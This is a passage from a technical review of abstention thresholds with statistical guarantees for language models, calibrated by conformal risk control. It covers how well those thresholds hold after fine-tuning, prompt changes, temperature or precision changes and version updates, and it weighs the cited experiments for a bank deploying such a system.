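Kotte's explanation is the minimum abstention rate derived earlier, (μ − α)/(1 − α). The next table gives this minimum for a target of 10%, with μ averaged over the five smaller models. The last column gives the best score's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. A useless score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

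| Data set | Base error rate μ | Minimum abstention | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (names) | 35.6% | 28.4% | 0.71 |
| Few-NERD (names) | 54.0% | 48.9% | 0.72 |
| WNUT-17 (names) | 48.0% | 42.2% | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | 44.1% | 37.9% | 0.82 |
| NQ Open (trivia) | 80.4% | 78.2% | 0.81 |
| MMLU, sciences (exam) | 51.6% | 46.2% | 0.60 |
| MMLU, humanities (exam) | 33.3% | 25.9% | 0.67 |
| JSON extraction | 3.3% | 0% | 0.82 |

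A high minimum makes a certified system less useful, but it does not rule out certification. Calibration used about 2,166 of NQ Open's 3,610 questions, and the models got about 425 of those right. Kotte's Hoeffding bound needs only 150 error-free answers to certify a 10% target, so a confidence score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have let the system answer about a fifth of the questions. But no configuration on NQ Open was certified even at a 20% target, because the actual scores mixed too many wrong answers in with the right ones.

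The small calibration sets were also an obstacle on the exam questions. Each MMLU set had 400 questions, of which about 240 were used for calibration, and on the sciences the models answered about 116 of these correctly. The Hoeffding bound needs at least 150 correct answers to certify a 10% target, even with a perfect ranking, so it could not have done so here. The exact binomial bound needs only 22 error-free answers. Some of these failures are therefore due to too little data and the choice of bound, and a bank in this position should label more questions before it gives up on the model.

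Agreement among samples was the best score on every data set except JSON extraction. Kotte also tried combining the scores with a logistic regression fitted on separate data. This raised the average AUROC by only 0.004 and yielded no certifications beyond those obtained with single scores.

Relaxing the target helped somewhat. The best bound certified 16% of the name-extraction cases, 8% of the trivia cases and 11% of the exam cases at a target of 30%, and 28%, 13% and 19% at a target of 40%. Larger models also helped, with average loss falling from 49% to 43% to 36% as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 7 to 14 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter model had a loss of 24% on CoNLL-2003, where it could be certified at a target of 25% and did not need to abstain at 30%.

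All six models date from 2024 or 2025. Models with a lower base error rate have a lower minimum, so the count of 80 is not a lasting limit on what abstention can achieve.

### Which bound to use at a loose target

The order of the bounds changed when Kotte relaxed the target. At 40%, Hoeffding certified 57 of 179 cases, betting 55 and Bernstein 48. The empirical Bernstein bound, with σ̂² for the observed variance of the loss, is

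R̂ + √( 2σ̂² ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The middle term is small when the losses vary little, but the last term does not depend on that variation, and Hoeffding's bound has no such term. With 500 answers and δ = 10%, Kotte's Hoeffding margin is 5.5 percentage points at any error rate. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the Bernstein margin is 3.8 points, 1.4 of which come from the last term. If 25% are wrong, the Bernstein margin is 6.1 points, so Hoeffding's bound is better.

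For right-or-wrong losses, the bank can avoid this choice by using the exact binomial bound. For graded losses, Kotte notes that Hoeffding–Bentkus is always at least as good as Hoeffding. Over five random splits, Hoeffding–Bentkus produced 479 certificates, compared with 409 for betting and 261 for Hoeffding.

### How often certified thresholds missed their target

None of Kotte's certified thresholds exceeded its target risk on the test data in his main split. Across all five splits, one threshold did so under each of the three bounds, a rate of at most 0.4%, compared with the 10% that the guarantee allows.

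This is weaker support for the theory than it appears. Most of the certificates were for JSON extraction, where the average loss was below the target before any abstention, so there was little chance of a violation. The bounds are also conservative. The betting procedure, for example, goes through the answers in 22 different orders and certifies a threshold only if the bet succeeds in all of them. Hoeffding–Bentkus is somewhat less conservative, and the loss exceeded the target for 6 of its 479 certificates (1.3%).

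Kotte also tested simpler policies, which tune a threshold on the calibration set without a confidence bound. They missed the target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, close to the 10% that his guarantee would permit. But they abstained on 85% to 87% of inputs, and a user could not know the failure rate in advance.

### What counts as a wrong answer

All these studies take their labels from an automatic test of correctness, so the guarantee limits labelled error, not true error.

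A test that works on one question set can fail on another. The language-model grader that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues chose for Temporal Sequences made four mistakes on their 100 hand-marked answers. Recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, made 13 with a cut-off of 0.5, and F1, which is also based on shared words, made 45 with a cut-off of 0.25. On short TriviaQA answers, recall and F1 made no mistakes and the language model made two.

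One of their sample questions, whose reference answer is "1pm to 4pm", suggests why. The model answers correctly but explains its reasoning, using 115 words in all. Few of these words appear in the reference, so the F1 is at most 0.23 and the test marks a right answer as wrong. Recall can instead mark a wrong answer as right. The question itself mentions 1pm and 4pm, so a response that repeats the schedule and then draws the wrong conclusion can still contain every word of the reference.

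Marking right answers as wrong makes the system abstain more than it needs to, but the true risk stays within the limit. Kotte marked trivia answers by exact match, which would reject "the USA" if the reference were "United States". If a quarter of the errors he recorded on TriviaQA were really right answers, the base error rate would be 33% instead of 44%, and the minimum abstention at a 10% target would fall from 38% to 26%. The marking may therefore make his hard tasks look harder than they are.

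A test that accepts wrong answers undermines the guarantee. The true joint risk can exceed the labelled one by the share of questions on which the system gives a wrong answer that the test accepts. For the selective risk, the excess is this share divided by the answer rate, so the same share of mislabelled answers adds more risk when the system answers fewer questions. On Temporal Sequences at the 5% target, the labelled joint risk was 3.5% and the system answered 67% of questions. If the test wrongly accepted 4 answers in every 100 questions, and the system showed all of them to the user, the true joint risk would be 7.5% and the true selective risk 11%.

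Stated risks are also hard to compare between studies, even when they use the same questions. On TriviaQA, Wang, Duan and colleagues count an answer as right if its semantic similarity to the reference is above 0.7, while Wang, Fan and Wang use a cut-off of 0.6. If both measure similarity in the same way, an answer that scores 0.65 is wrong in the first study but right in the second. Similarity is also a questionable measure of correctness, because two sentences that differ only in a date can be very similar even though one is false.

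When Wang, Fan and Wang replaced similarity with a measure of shared word sequences, their method still met its targets, as expected, because calibration and test used the same measure. But the change affected which targets were achievable. On CoQA, where the passage often contains the exact words of the reference answer, weaker models could meet stricter targets than before, only because the definition of an error had changed.

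The bank should therefore have someone mark a random sample of the displayed answers by hand, separately from the automatic marks used for calibration. The sample should come from displayed answers because a wrongly accepted answer does harm only if a customer sees it.

### The limits of random splits

A random split makes the calibration and test questions exchangeable by construction. The experiments can therefore test whether the mathematics and code are right when exchangeability holds, but not whether it holds in use, although the guarantee depends on it. TRON's missed targets and the impossible answer rates in the Gemini study show why the mathematics and code are worth checking.

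The guarantee may not hold for questions that customers ask later, because those are not drawn at random from the same pool as the calibration questions. When Kotte calibrated on one data set and tested on another, the selective risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

In the random-split experiments, the same model version produced both the calibration and test answers. Testing a threshold that is kept after the model version changes requires calibrating on one version and counting the errors of another.

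## Experiments that change the model and keep the threshold

Researchers have changed a model's weights, serving settings or prompt, kept the old threshold, and tested it on questions from the same source as before. Most used classification or multiple-choice tasks and measured set coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right label. Only one of the experiments below counts wrong answers from a system that abstains and keeps its threshold.

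### Fine-tuning on one task after another

Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned five open models from the Pythia, Llama-3 and Mistral families, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on sequences of tasks. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the frozen weights. They targeted 90% set coverage.

The table shows set coverage, in percent, for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Each row uses a threshold fixed before the first step of training, and each column gives coverage after a further step. The last row averages the six tasks. All figures come from a single training run.

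| Tested on | Before | After SST-2 | After MRPC | After CoLA | After MNLI | After QNLI | After RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 75 | 90 | 89 |
| MRPC | 92 | 76 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| CoLA | 92 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 81 | 80 | 80 |
| MNLI | 87 | 34 | 70 | 67 | 97 | 80 | 100 |
| QNLI | 87 | 64 | 96 | 45 | 92 | 96 | 98 |
| RTE | 93 | 70 | 93 | 51 | 83 | 92 | 92 |
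| Average | 90.0 | 67.0 | 86.5 | 65.5 | 87.8 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

The first step trained the model on SST-2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. This cut set coverage from 87% to 34% on MNLI, a different task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on MNLI changed by only two percentage points, but it started at 30%, about what guessing among three labels would give, so it had little room to fall. The case is therefore weak evidence that set coverage fails before accuracy does. It does show that coverage under a kept threshold may fall sharply after one unrelated update. The new set coverage is close to the accuracy, as one would expect if the sets had shrunk to about one label each.

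Some of the losses reversed as training continued. Set coverage on MNLI was back at 97% after training on MNLI and reached 100% at the end of the sequence. The average over the six tasks was then 93.2%, above the target. However, the paper's summary table lists a 15-point loss for this model at the end of the same sequence, averaged over three runs. Shihab and colleagues put the typical spread between runs at one to three points, so the two tables are hard to reconcile.

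The largest Llama-3 model, with 8 billion parameters, better supports Shihab and colleagues' main claim. Its set coverage on the GLUE sequence fell from 92% to 61%, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Across all five models and seven classification-style sequences, set coverage fell by 20.6 points on average and accuracy by 5.4. They report that set coverage fell 3.4 times as much as accuracy on average, although the rounded losses in their table give a ratio of about 4. The ratio was lowest for the smallest Pythia model and highest for the largest Llama-3 model. They suggest that larger models produce more sharply peaked probabilities, so a small change in the weights can change the scores a lot without changing which label is most probable.

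To test this explanation, they examined what predicted the change in set coverage across the 36 combinations of task and training step in the Pythia example. The change in accuracy explained 18% of the variance, while the largest gap between the old and new score distributions explained 89%. The second figure is partly built in, because the lemma given earlier makes the largest gap the upper limit on the change in set coverage. The low figure for accuracy is more useful, because it means that anyone relying on an accuracy benchmark would have missed the change in coverage.

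Methods that protect a model's accuracy during fine-tuning did little to preserve set coverage at the old threshold. Shihab and colleagues tried ten of them on the largest Llama-3 model, using a sequence that mixes several kinds of change. The method that best preserved accuracy replayed 5% of the earlier training examples. It held the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but set coverage still fell by 22.8 points. With the other nine, set coverage fell by between 22.9 and 30.2 points.

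### Choosing the threshold again for each task

The same mixed sequence served for a comparison of ways to adjust the threshold, all on the largest Llama-3 model.

| Threshold used on the updated model | Set coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Kept threshold | 33.1 |
| One threshold from the latest task's labels | 12.8 |
| Probabilities rescaled by one fitted temperature per task | 11.4 |
| One threshold from the pooled labels of all tasks | 5.6 |
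| A threshold per task, from 200 labels each | 1.8 |
| A threshold per task, from 1,000 fresh labels each | 1.1 |

The pooled threshold falls short because it meets its target only on average over the tasks. Vovk's predictor similarly has different error rates for men and women. A bank that pooled its questions about mortgages and card fraud could likewise meet its target error rate overall but exceed it on one of the two topics.

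Shihab and colleagues call the per-task version calibration replay. They set aside 200 labelled examples for each task and never train on them, because a model may do better on examples it has learned from than on new ones, which would make the threshold too lenient. After every update, they run the new model on these examples and compute a new threshold. This cut the average loss of set coverage across the five models and seven sequences from 20.6 points to 1.5.

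Most of the remaining loss is probably sampling error. With 200 labels and a 90% target, the procedure sets the threshold at the 181st smallest score. If the data are exchangeable, the expected set coverage is 181/201, or just over 90%, so there should be no average loss. But coverage from individual thresholds varies around that value, by about 1.7 points on average. The reported loss of 1.8 points is consistent with this if it counts deviations in both directions. The loss also shrinks as the buffer of labels grows, from 4.8 points with 50 labels to 0.6 with 1,000, as expected from sampling error.

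In their comparison with the ten accuracy-preserving methods, Shihab and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 1.9 points for calibration replay, against 8.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. The 1.9 cannot be right, because calibration replay only chooses the threshold again, and the threshold decides which labels enter a prediction set without affecting which label the model scores highest. Another table gives the accuracy loss for the same model and sequence as 8 points both with and without the new thresholds. The paper is a preprint, and its code and logs are promised only on acceptance, so outsiders cannot yet trace the error. The error does not affect the logic of the repair, which follows from exchangeability, but it is a reason to treat the exact sizes of the losses with care.

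The repair also takes less work here than it would for the bank. The right option in a multiple-choice question stays the same whichever model answers, so the stored labels can be reused for every later version. When a new version writes free-text answers, a person or a program has to mark them.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Providers usually train a chat model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference optimization it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared these stages in four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in four different orders. Overconfidence, the average probability of the chosen option minus the accuracy, was 9.3 percentage points higher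 after preference optimization than after supervised fine-tuning (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 10.1).

Moon did not carry a threshold from one stage to the next, so this result does not measure the risk of keeping one. But it suggests that if accuracy stays the same and average confidence rises by nine points, more answers, including wrong ones, will tend to clear an old threshold. How many do so depends on which answers gain confidence. An answer that rises from 30% to 40%, for example, still falls below a threshold of 75%. Moon also cautions that the stage comparisons are observational and that the four families are not independent, because two of them share nearly the same recipe.

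Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, separate the ability to solve problems from the decision to show an answer. They trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 400 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers without penalizing wrong ones. They then froze the weights and used conformal risk control to choose a cutoff for the joint risk. Each answer's score is the average surprisal (−log p) of the 10% of its tokens with the highest surprisal, and the system withholds answers whose score reaches the cutoff.

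The gain in solving ability carried over to Omni-MATH, a set of problems from outside the training data. The trained models correctly answered 4.3 to 12.8 percentage points more of the problems than the untrained models did under the same token limits. But the trained 8-billion-parameter model still needed a cutoff. When it showed every completed answer at a limit of 4,000 tokens (the "4K" setting), it was wrong on 30.3% of all problems. With a cutoff calibrated on labelled Omni-MATH problems for a target of 6.5%, the joint risk was 5.8%.

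The 30.3% joint risk was measured with no cutoff, so the drop to 5.8% shows the benefit of having a cutoff, not the harm of keeping one from the earlier problems. After calibration, the system met its target for joint risk but answered only 16.6% of the problems correctly, so about a quarter of the answers it showed were wrong.

### The same weights at another temperature or precision

Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the same weights but changed how the server ran them. They tested eight open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in twelve settings, which combined three levels of numerical precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. For each setting, they calibrated a threshold for 90% set coverage and then applied it in all twelve.

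The table gives results averaged over the eight models, with the server running at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. "Matched" means calibration used the same setting as the server. The last two columns give the average and worst results with thresholds from the eleven other settings.

| Benchmark | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
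| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting text into 14 categories) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

On MMLU-Pro, a change in serving settings alone could reduce set coverage from 90% to about 51%. A lower temperature moves probability from the less likely options to the most likely one. On hard questions, the model often doesn't rank the right option first, so that option loses probability and drops out of the set.

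The loss on MMLU-Pro occurs mainly at this low temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that set coverage with mismatched thresholds averaged 84.2% over all four server temperatures at 4-bit precision. It was 63.9% at a temperature of 0.5, so it must have averaged about 91% at the other three. The 91% average is on target only because some pairs of settings gave too much set coverage and others too little.

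Some mismatches raise set coverage even at the low temperature. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on DBpedia-14, matched calibration gave 90.8% and mismatched calibration 94.6% on average. But with all four server temperatures included, the mismatched average for the same model and benchmark was 56.7%. The model or benchmark alone therefore doesn't determine whether a mismatch does harm, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicts which mismatches do.

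The loss of coverage also depends on the score. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on CommonsenseQA, mismatched calibration reduced set coverage from 91.3% to 84.6%. With RAPS, a different score that gives larger sets on this task, coverage fell only from 95.2% to 93.7%.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either temperature or precision is enough to cause a loss. The evidence for precision is weaker, because each mismatched average covers eleven calibration settings, nine of which differ from the server in temperature. The averages therefore can't show the effect of precision alone. This matters to a bank that computes its scores at one fixed temperature, because precision may be the only setting its provider changes.

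A rule about output length can also have a large effect. Chen and Li ran the untrained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with the 4K limit. When the model reasoned without interruption, it usually ran out of tokens before answering, and it answered 7.6% of problems correctly and 0.4% incorrectly. When they inserted a marker that ended the reasoning early and left room for an answer, the same weights answered 28.6% correctly and 10.6% incorrectly. The token limit had been acting as a crude form of abstention, and preventing this with the marker raised the selective risk from 5% to 27%. Neither setup had a confidence threshold, so a bank that monitored only its thresholds would have missed the cause.

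### Thresholds that are safe in every setting

Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested two precautions for a server whose setting is unknown. The simpler one, described earlier, is to always use the most cautious threshold, which here is the one of the twelve that admits the most labels.

The other method tries to identify the current setting from the model's probabilities. It uses half of the labelled data to calibrate a threshold for each of the twelve settings, at 95% set coverage instead of 90%, and the other half to train and calibrate a classifier. For a new question, it computes the size of the prediction set under each threshold. The classifier takes these twelve sizes and lists the settings that could have produced them. The list includes the true setting at least 95% of the time. The method then applies the most cautious threshold among the listed settings. The right label can be missing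 if the list omits the true setting or if the threshold fails, and the two chances add up to at most 10%.

The table gives the average number of options in each method's prediction sets on MMLU-Pro, with set coverage in parentheses. Questions in MMLU-Pro have about 9.5 options on average. The server runs at 4-bit precision throughout.

| Threshold | Server at temperature 0.5 | Average over four temperatures |
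|---|---|---|
| Matched to the server | 7.1 (90.2%) | 7.1 (90.1%) |
| Most cautious of twelve | 7.5 (91.9%) | 8.9 (97.9%) |
| Most cautious of the plausible settings | 8.6 (97.1%) | 9.2 (99.3%) |

At a temperature of 0.5, the most cautious of the twelve thresholds has little downside, because a cautious threshold is needed at this temperature anyway. At higher temperatures, the options have more similar probabilities, so the same threshold includes nearly all of them. Set coverage rises to 98%, but the sets contain an average of 8.9 out of 9.5 options and so give the user almost no information.

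The more elaborate method produces larger sets, even though it adapts to each question. It must split its permitted 10% of failures between two stages, so each threshold can allow only 5%. Doula and Mühlhäuser present it as a stricter reference point, not an improvement.

These models are weak on MMLU-Pro, and even matched sets contain seven options. On MobileActions, the most cautious threshold enlarged the sets much less, from an average of about 1.05 labels to 1.07 at a temperature of 0.5. The method is therefore practical when the model is good at the task and the settings differ little, which is also when keeping the threshold unchanged does the least harm.

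### A new prompt

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) ran the only test that measures selective risk directly, in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. The score was the probability of the chosen option. They calibrated a threshold with the exact binomial bound for a selective risk of at most 10%, with δ = 5%. Then they changed the prompt, either by rewriting it in formal academic language or by asking the model to reason step by step.

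| Prompt and threshold | Answer rate | Selective risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, calibrated threshold | 86.9% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| Formal prompt, kept threshold | 90.0% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Reasoning prompt, kept threshold | 67.4% | 20.3% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning prompt, recalibrated threshold | 36.0% | 6.7% | 2.4% |

(The joint risk is the product of the other two columns.)

The formal prompt made almost no difference, and recalibration did not change its results. With the reasoning prompt, the selective risk at the kept threshold was twice the target. Recalibration brought the risk back below 10%, but the system then answered only 36% of the questions.

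Salem and colleagues explain that the reasoning prompt makes the model spread its probability more widely, so the old threshold lets through too many doubtful answers. This explanation is incomplete, because spreading the probability lowers the confidence scores and so makes the model abstain more, and the answer rate did drop. For the risk to rise at the same time, the model must also have become less accurate, or its scores must have become worse at ranking its answers.

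Their figures suggest that accuracy fell. With the original prompt, the model got 12.6% of the questions wrong when it answered all of them. With the reasoning prompt, the system showed users wrong answers to 13.7% of all questions, not counting any wrong answers it withheld. A bank that monitored only the answer rate would have seen the system answer fewer questions and might have felt reassured.

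The selective risk in this table is an average over 500 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves. Even with the original prompt, the test error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of splits, although δ was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but sampling error in the test half accounts for most of the excess, as in the experiments of Wang, Duan and colleagues. The jump to 20.3% is far too large for sampling error to explain, though it was measured with only one model, one question set and one prompt.

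In Moon's experiments, where the model itself decided whether to answer, a line about the format of the reply affected abstention far more than the number meant to control the risk. The prompts stated a scoring rule under which the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeded a given level. With that level at 75%, the twelve model checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With this line in place, raising the stated level from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. If the threshold is instead applied outside the model, raising λ can never lead to more answers.

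### From lost set coverage to wrong answers

Apart from the prompt test, the experiments above that kept the threshold measured set coverage, while the bank cares about wrong answers shown to customers. The two are related, but coverage can fall without customers seeing more wrong answers.

Suppose the confidence score is the probability of the model's chosen option and the system answers when this is at least λ. If it answers wrongly, the wrong option has a probability of at least λ, so the right option has at most 1 − λ. Therefore

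R(λ) ≤ P( the right option has probability at most 1 − λ ).

The right-hand side is the share of questions on which a prediction set containing every option with a probability above 1 − λ would miss the right option. When such sets have 90% set coverage, the joint risk at λ is at most 10%. If an update reduces their set coverage to 64%, the limit rises to 36%. The actual joint risk may still be small, because the right option can have a low probability without any wrong option reaching λ.

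Whether the risk rises depends largely on whether the probabilities become more or less concentrated. Take a question with four options to which the model gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, and suppose that the second option is right. With λ = 0.75, the set contains the two options above 0.25, including the right one, and the system abstains. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the first two probabilities to 0.79 and 0.20. The set now misses the right option and the system shows the wrong answer, so set coverage and joint risk both get worse.

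When probabilities become less concentrated, set coverage can fall sharply even as the system shows fewer wrong labels. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on DBpedia-14, using the worst calibration setting for each of the four server temperatures, set coverage averaged 22.0%, compared with 90.2% for matched calibration. The sets contained just 0.222 labels on average, so at least 77% of them were empty. Right labels made up 0.220 of that average, which leaves about 0.002 wrong labels per question. A system that treated an empty set as an abstention would have been nearly useless to customers, but it would have shown a wrong label on only about 0.2% of questions, compared with up to 0.7% under matched calibration.

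The fine-tuning results probably belong with the first case, where both measures get worse. Shihab and colleagues attribute the lost set coverage to sharply peaked probabilities, and the rise in overconfidence that Moon found is consistent with this. But Shihab and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers would have cleared a confidence threshold, so the size of the increase in joint risk is unknown. Selective risk is even harder to infer because it also depends on how many right answers clear the threshold. The reasoning prompt raised selective risk even as the answer rate fell.

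The guarantees in the set-coverage experiments are also marginal, whereas the bank's threshold has a high-probability guarantee, which gives it a margin of about 0.9 percentage points in the earlier example with 1,000 calibration questions. That margin might absorb a small change like the formal prompt, but not losses of around 20 or 30 points. On MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.5, average mismatched set coverage varied by less than one percentage point between Doula and Mühlhäuser's three random splits for every model, so the large losses did not come from a few unlucky calibration sets. A high-probability version of the same threshold, with a margin of a point or two, would also have missed its target in those settings.

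## Observations of released models and their updates

Most of the experiments above changed one thing at a time. A released successor may combine new training data, new training methods and a different size, and the customer doesn't control which of these change. How well a kept threshold works depends on how often the successor is wrong, how it distributes its confidence scores and how many questions it answers. Published comparisons of released models usually measure only one of these quantities.

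### Right answers that successors get wrong

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in six updates to open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both versions answered each question once, at temperature zero, on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Sheng and Lu treat the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a special case because the newer model was 29 percentage points more accurate on average.

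The table shows the other five updates on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The percentages are shares of all questions, calculated from the published counts.

| Update | Base error rate, old → new | Negative flips | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | 58.5% → 56.4% | 12.2% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | 68.3% → 68.9% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | 72.5% → 70.7% | 7.8% | 9.6% |
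| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | 66.7% → 58.5% | 9.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2 | 70.7% → 56.5% | 7.2% | 21.4% |

Four of the five updates lowered the base error rate, but all five turned right answers into wrong ones (negative flips) on at least 7% of the questions. The bound given earlier for the new version's joint risk is the old version's risk at a slightly lower threshold plus the share of negative flips. It is therefore above a 5% target for all five updates, even if no confidence score changes.

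Flips from right to wrong were rarer on benchmarks where the models were already accurate. Qwen3 missed only 2.6% of the GSM8K questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, compared with 29.3% on MMLU-Pro. The worst case was Mistral on MATH, where the new version missed 248 of the 449 problems that the old version had answered correctly (55%), although overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

Some of these flips probably occurred on questions that the old version had answered correctly by guessing. On GPQA, where the models' accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, the new versions lost between 29% and 47% of the old versions' right answers. The flips on MMLU-Pro were also concentrated among questions on which the old version had low confidence. A bank that abstained on such questions would have withheld many of those right answers even before the update.

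### Predicting the flips

A negative flip raises the joint risk only if the new version's confidence in its wrong answer clears the threshold. On MMLU-Pro, Sheng and Lu found that among the questions the old version got right, the new version was usually less confident in the flips than in the answers that stayed right, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to withhold flips before correct answers, although Sheng and Lu did not apply one.

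Including questions that the old version had got wrong lowered the AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.63. The new version also has low confidence on many of those questions, which can't be negative flips. The drop matters to someone looking for flips, but much less to the bank, which wants to withhold wrong answers whether or not the errors are new.

Confidence was less useful on MATH and the programming benchmarks, where Sheng and Lu often predicted flips better by adding a signal that compares the two versions. One such signal, likelihood drift, measures how much more probability the new version assigns to its answer than the old version assigns to that same answer. It improved the prediction for three of the five updates on MATH. But no signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single signal. The signals that compare versions also require token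 probabilities from both.

### Falling back to the old version

If a signal could identify the likely flips, the bank could send those questions back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, rerouting the 10% of questions with the highest estimated risk. Rerouting a random 10% would have repaired about 10% of the flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired, using new version's confidence | Flips repaired, using a comparison of versions | Change in accuracy with the comparison (points) |
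|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 |

Rerouting also loses answers that only the new version gets right, so repairing flips did not necessarily improve accuracy. The one clear gain was about three programming problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu acknowledge that they selected the signals after seeing the results, and they present the trial as a proof of concept.

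Fallback would not preserve the bank's guarantee either, because the new version would still answer 90% of the questions. The bank would have to calibrate the two models and the rule that chooses between them as a single new version.

### How confidence scores move between releases

Two studies prompted successive commercial models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had models judge whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some deliberately unanswerable. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Accuracy in Hsiao's study is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful texts.

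| Release | Accuracy, Hsiao | Calibration error, Hsiao | Accuracy, ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Calibration error, ffrench-Constant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% | 8.4% | 57.8% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 9.1% | 70.8% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 10.2% | 69.0% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 17.7% | 69.4% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 13.1% | 82.7% | 8.6% |

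Across the three Sonnet releases, calibration error rose slightly on the judging task and fell substantially on the multiple-choice questions. The rise is small enough that sampling error may account for much of it. Still, the bank could not have predicted how the scores would change on one task from how they changed on the other, so it has little reason to expect either task to predict how they will change on its own customers' questions.

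Hsiao also measured how evenly the models used the range of possible scores, with 100% for a perfectly even spread. This figure rose from 71.3% for Sonnet 4 to 81.9% for Sonnet 4.6, while accuracy moved by less than one point, so an accuracy benchmark would not show the change in scores. Neither the spread nor the calibration error determines what happens when a threshold is kept after an update, because both average over the whole range of scores, while the result depends on the answers that score above the threshold.

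Some shifts in confidence leave the ranking of answers almost intact. In the model families where Moon found more overconfidence after preference optimization, accuracy barely changed. After Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with one fitted temperature, the AUROC before and after preference optimization differed by at most 0.016. Moving the abstention threshold would be enough to correct for such an update.

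Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, tested three Llama releases with 70 billion parameters each. They gave each model a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had it fill in another as that person. They then compared the correlations between questionnaires with those in a panel of 2,058 people. Across 14 pairs of questionnaires, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each got the direction of the correlation right in 13, and the newer Llama 3.3 in only 10. Lee and Wang call the ranking indicative only, given the small panel. The result is a reason to check each release, but it is relevant here only by analogy, because the paper uses "calibration" in another sense and the result does not show whether a model's confidence matches its correctness.

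An update can also make the confidence score unavailable. According to Hsiao, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned token probabilities, but Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned them and GPT-5 did not, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them. A bank that had calibrated a threshold on token probability with Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have applied it to the successor.

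### Answer rates and errors on one question set

The most useful published figures for successive models come from AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that models may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, reports accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly, along with an index that adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining.

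These two numbers are enough to recover the quantities that matter here. Write c for the accuracy and I for the index, both in percent, and count every answer as either right or wrong. Since I is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones,

- the share of questions answered wrongly is c − I,
- the answer rate is 2c − I, and
- the selective risk is (c − I) / (2c − I).

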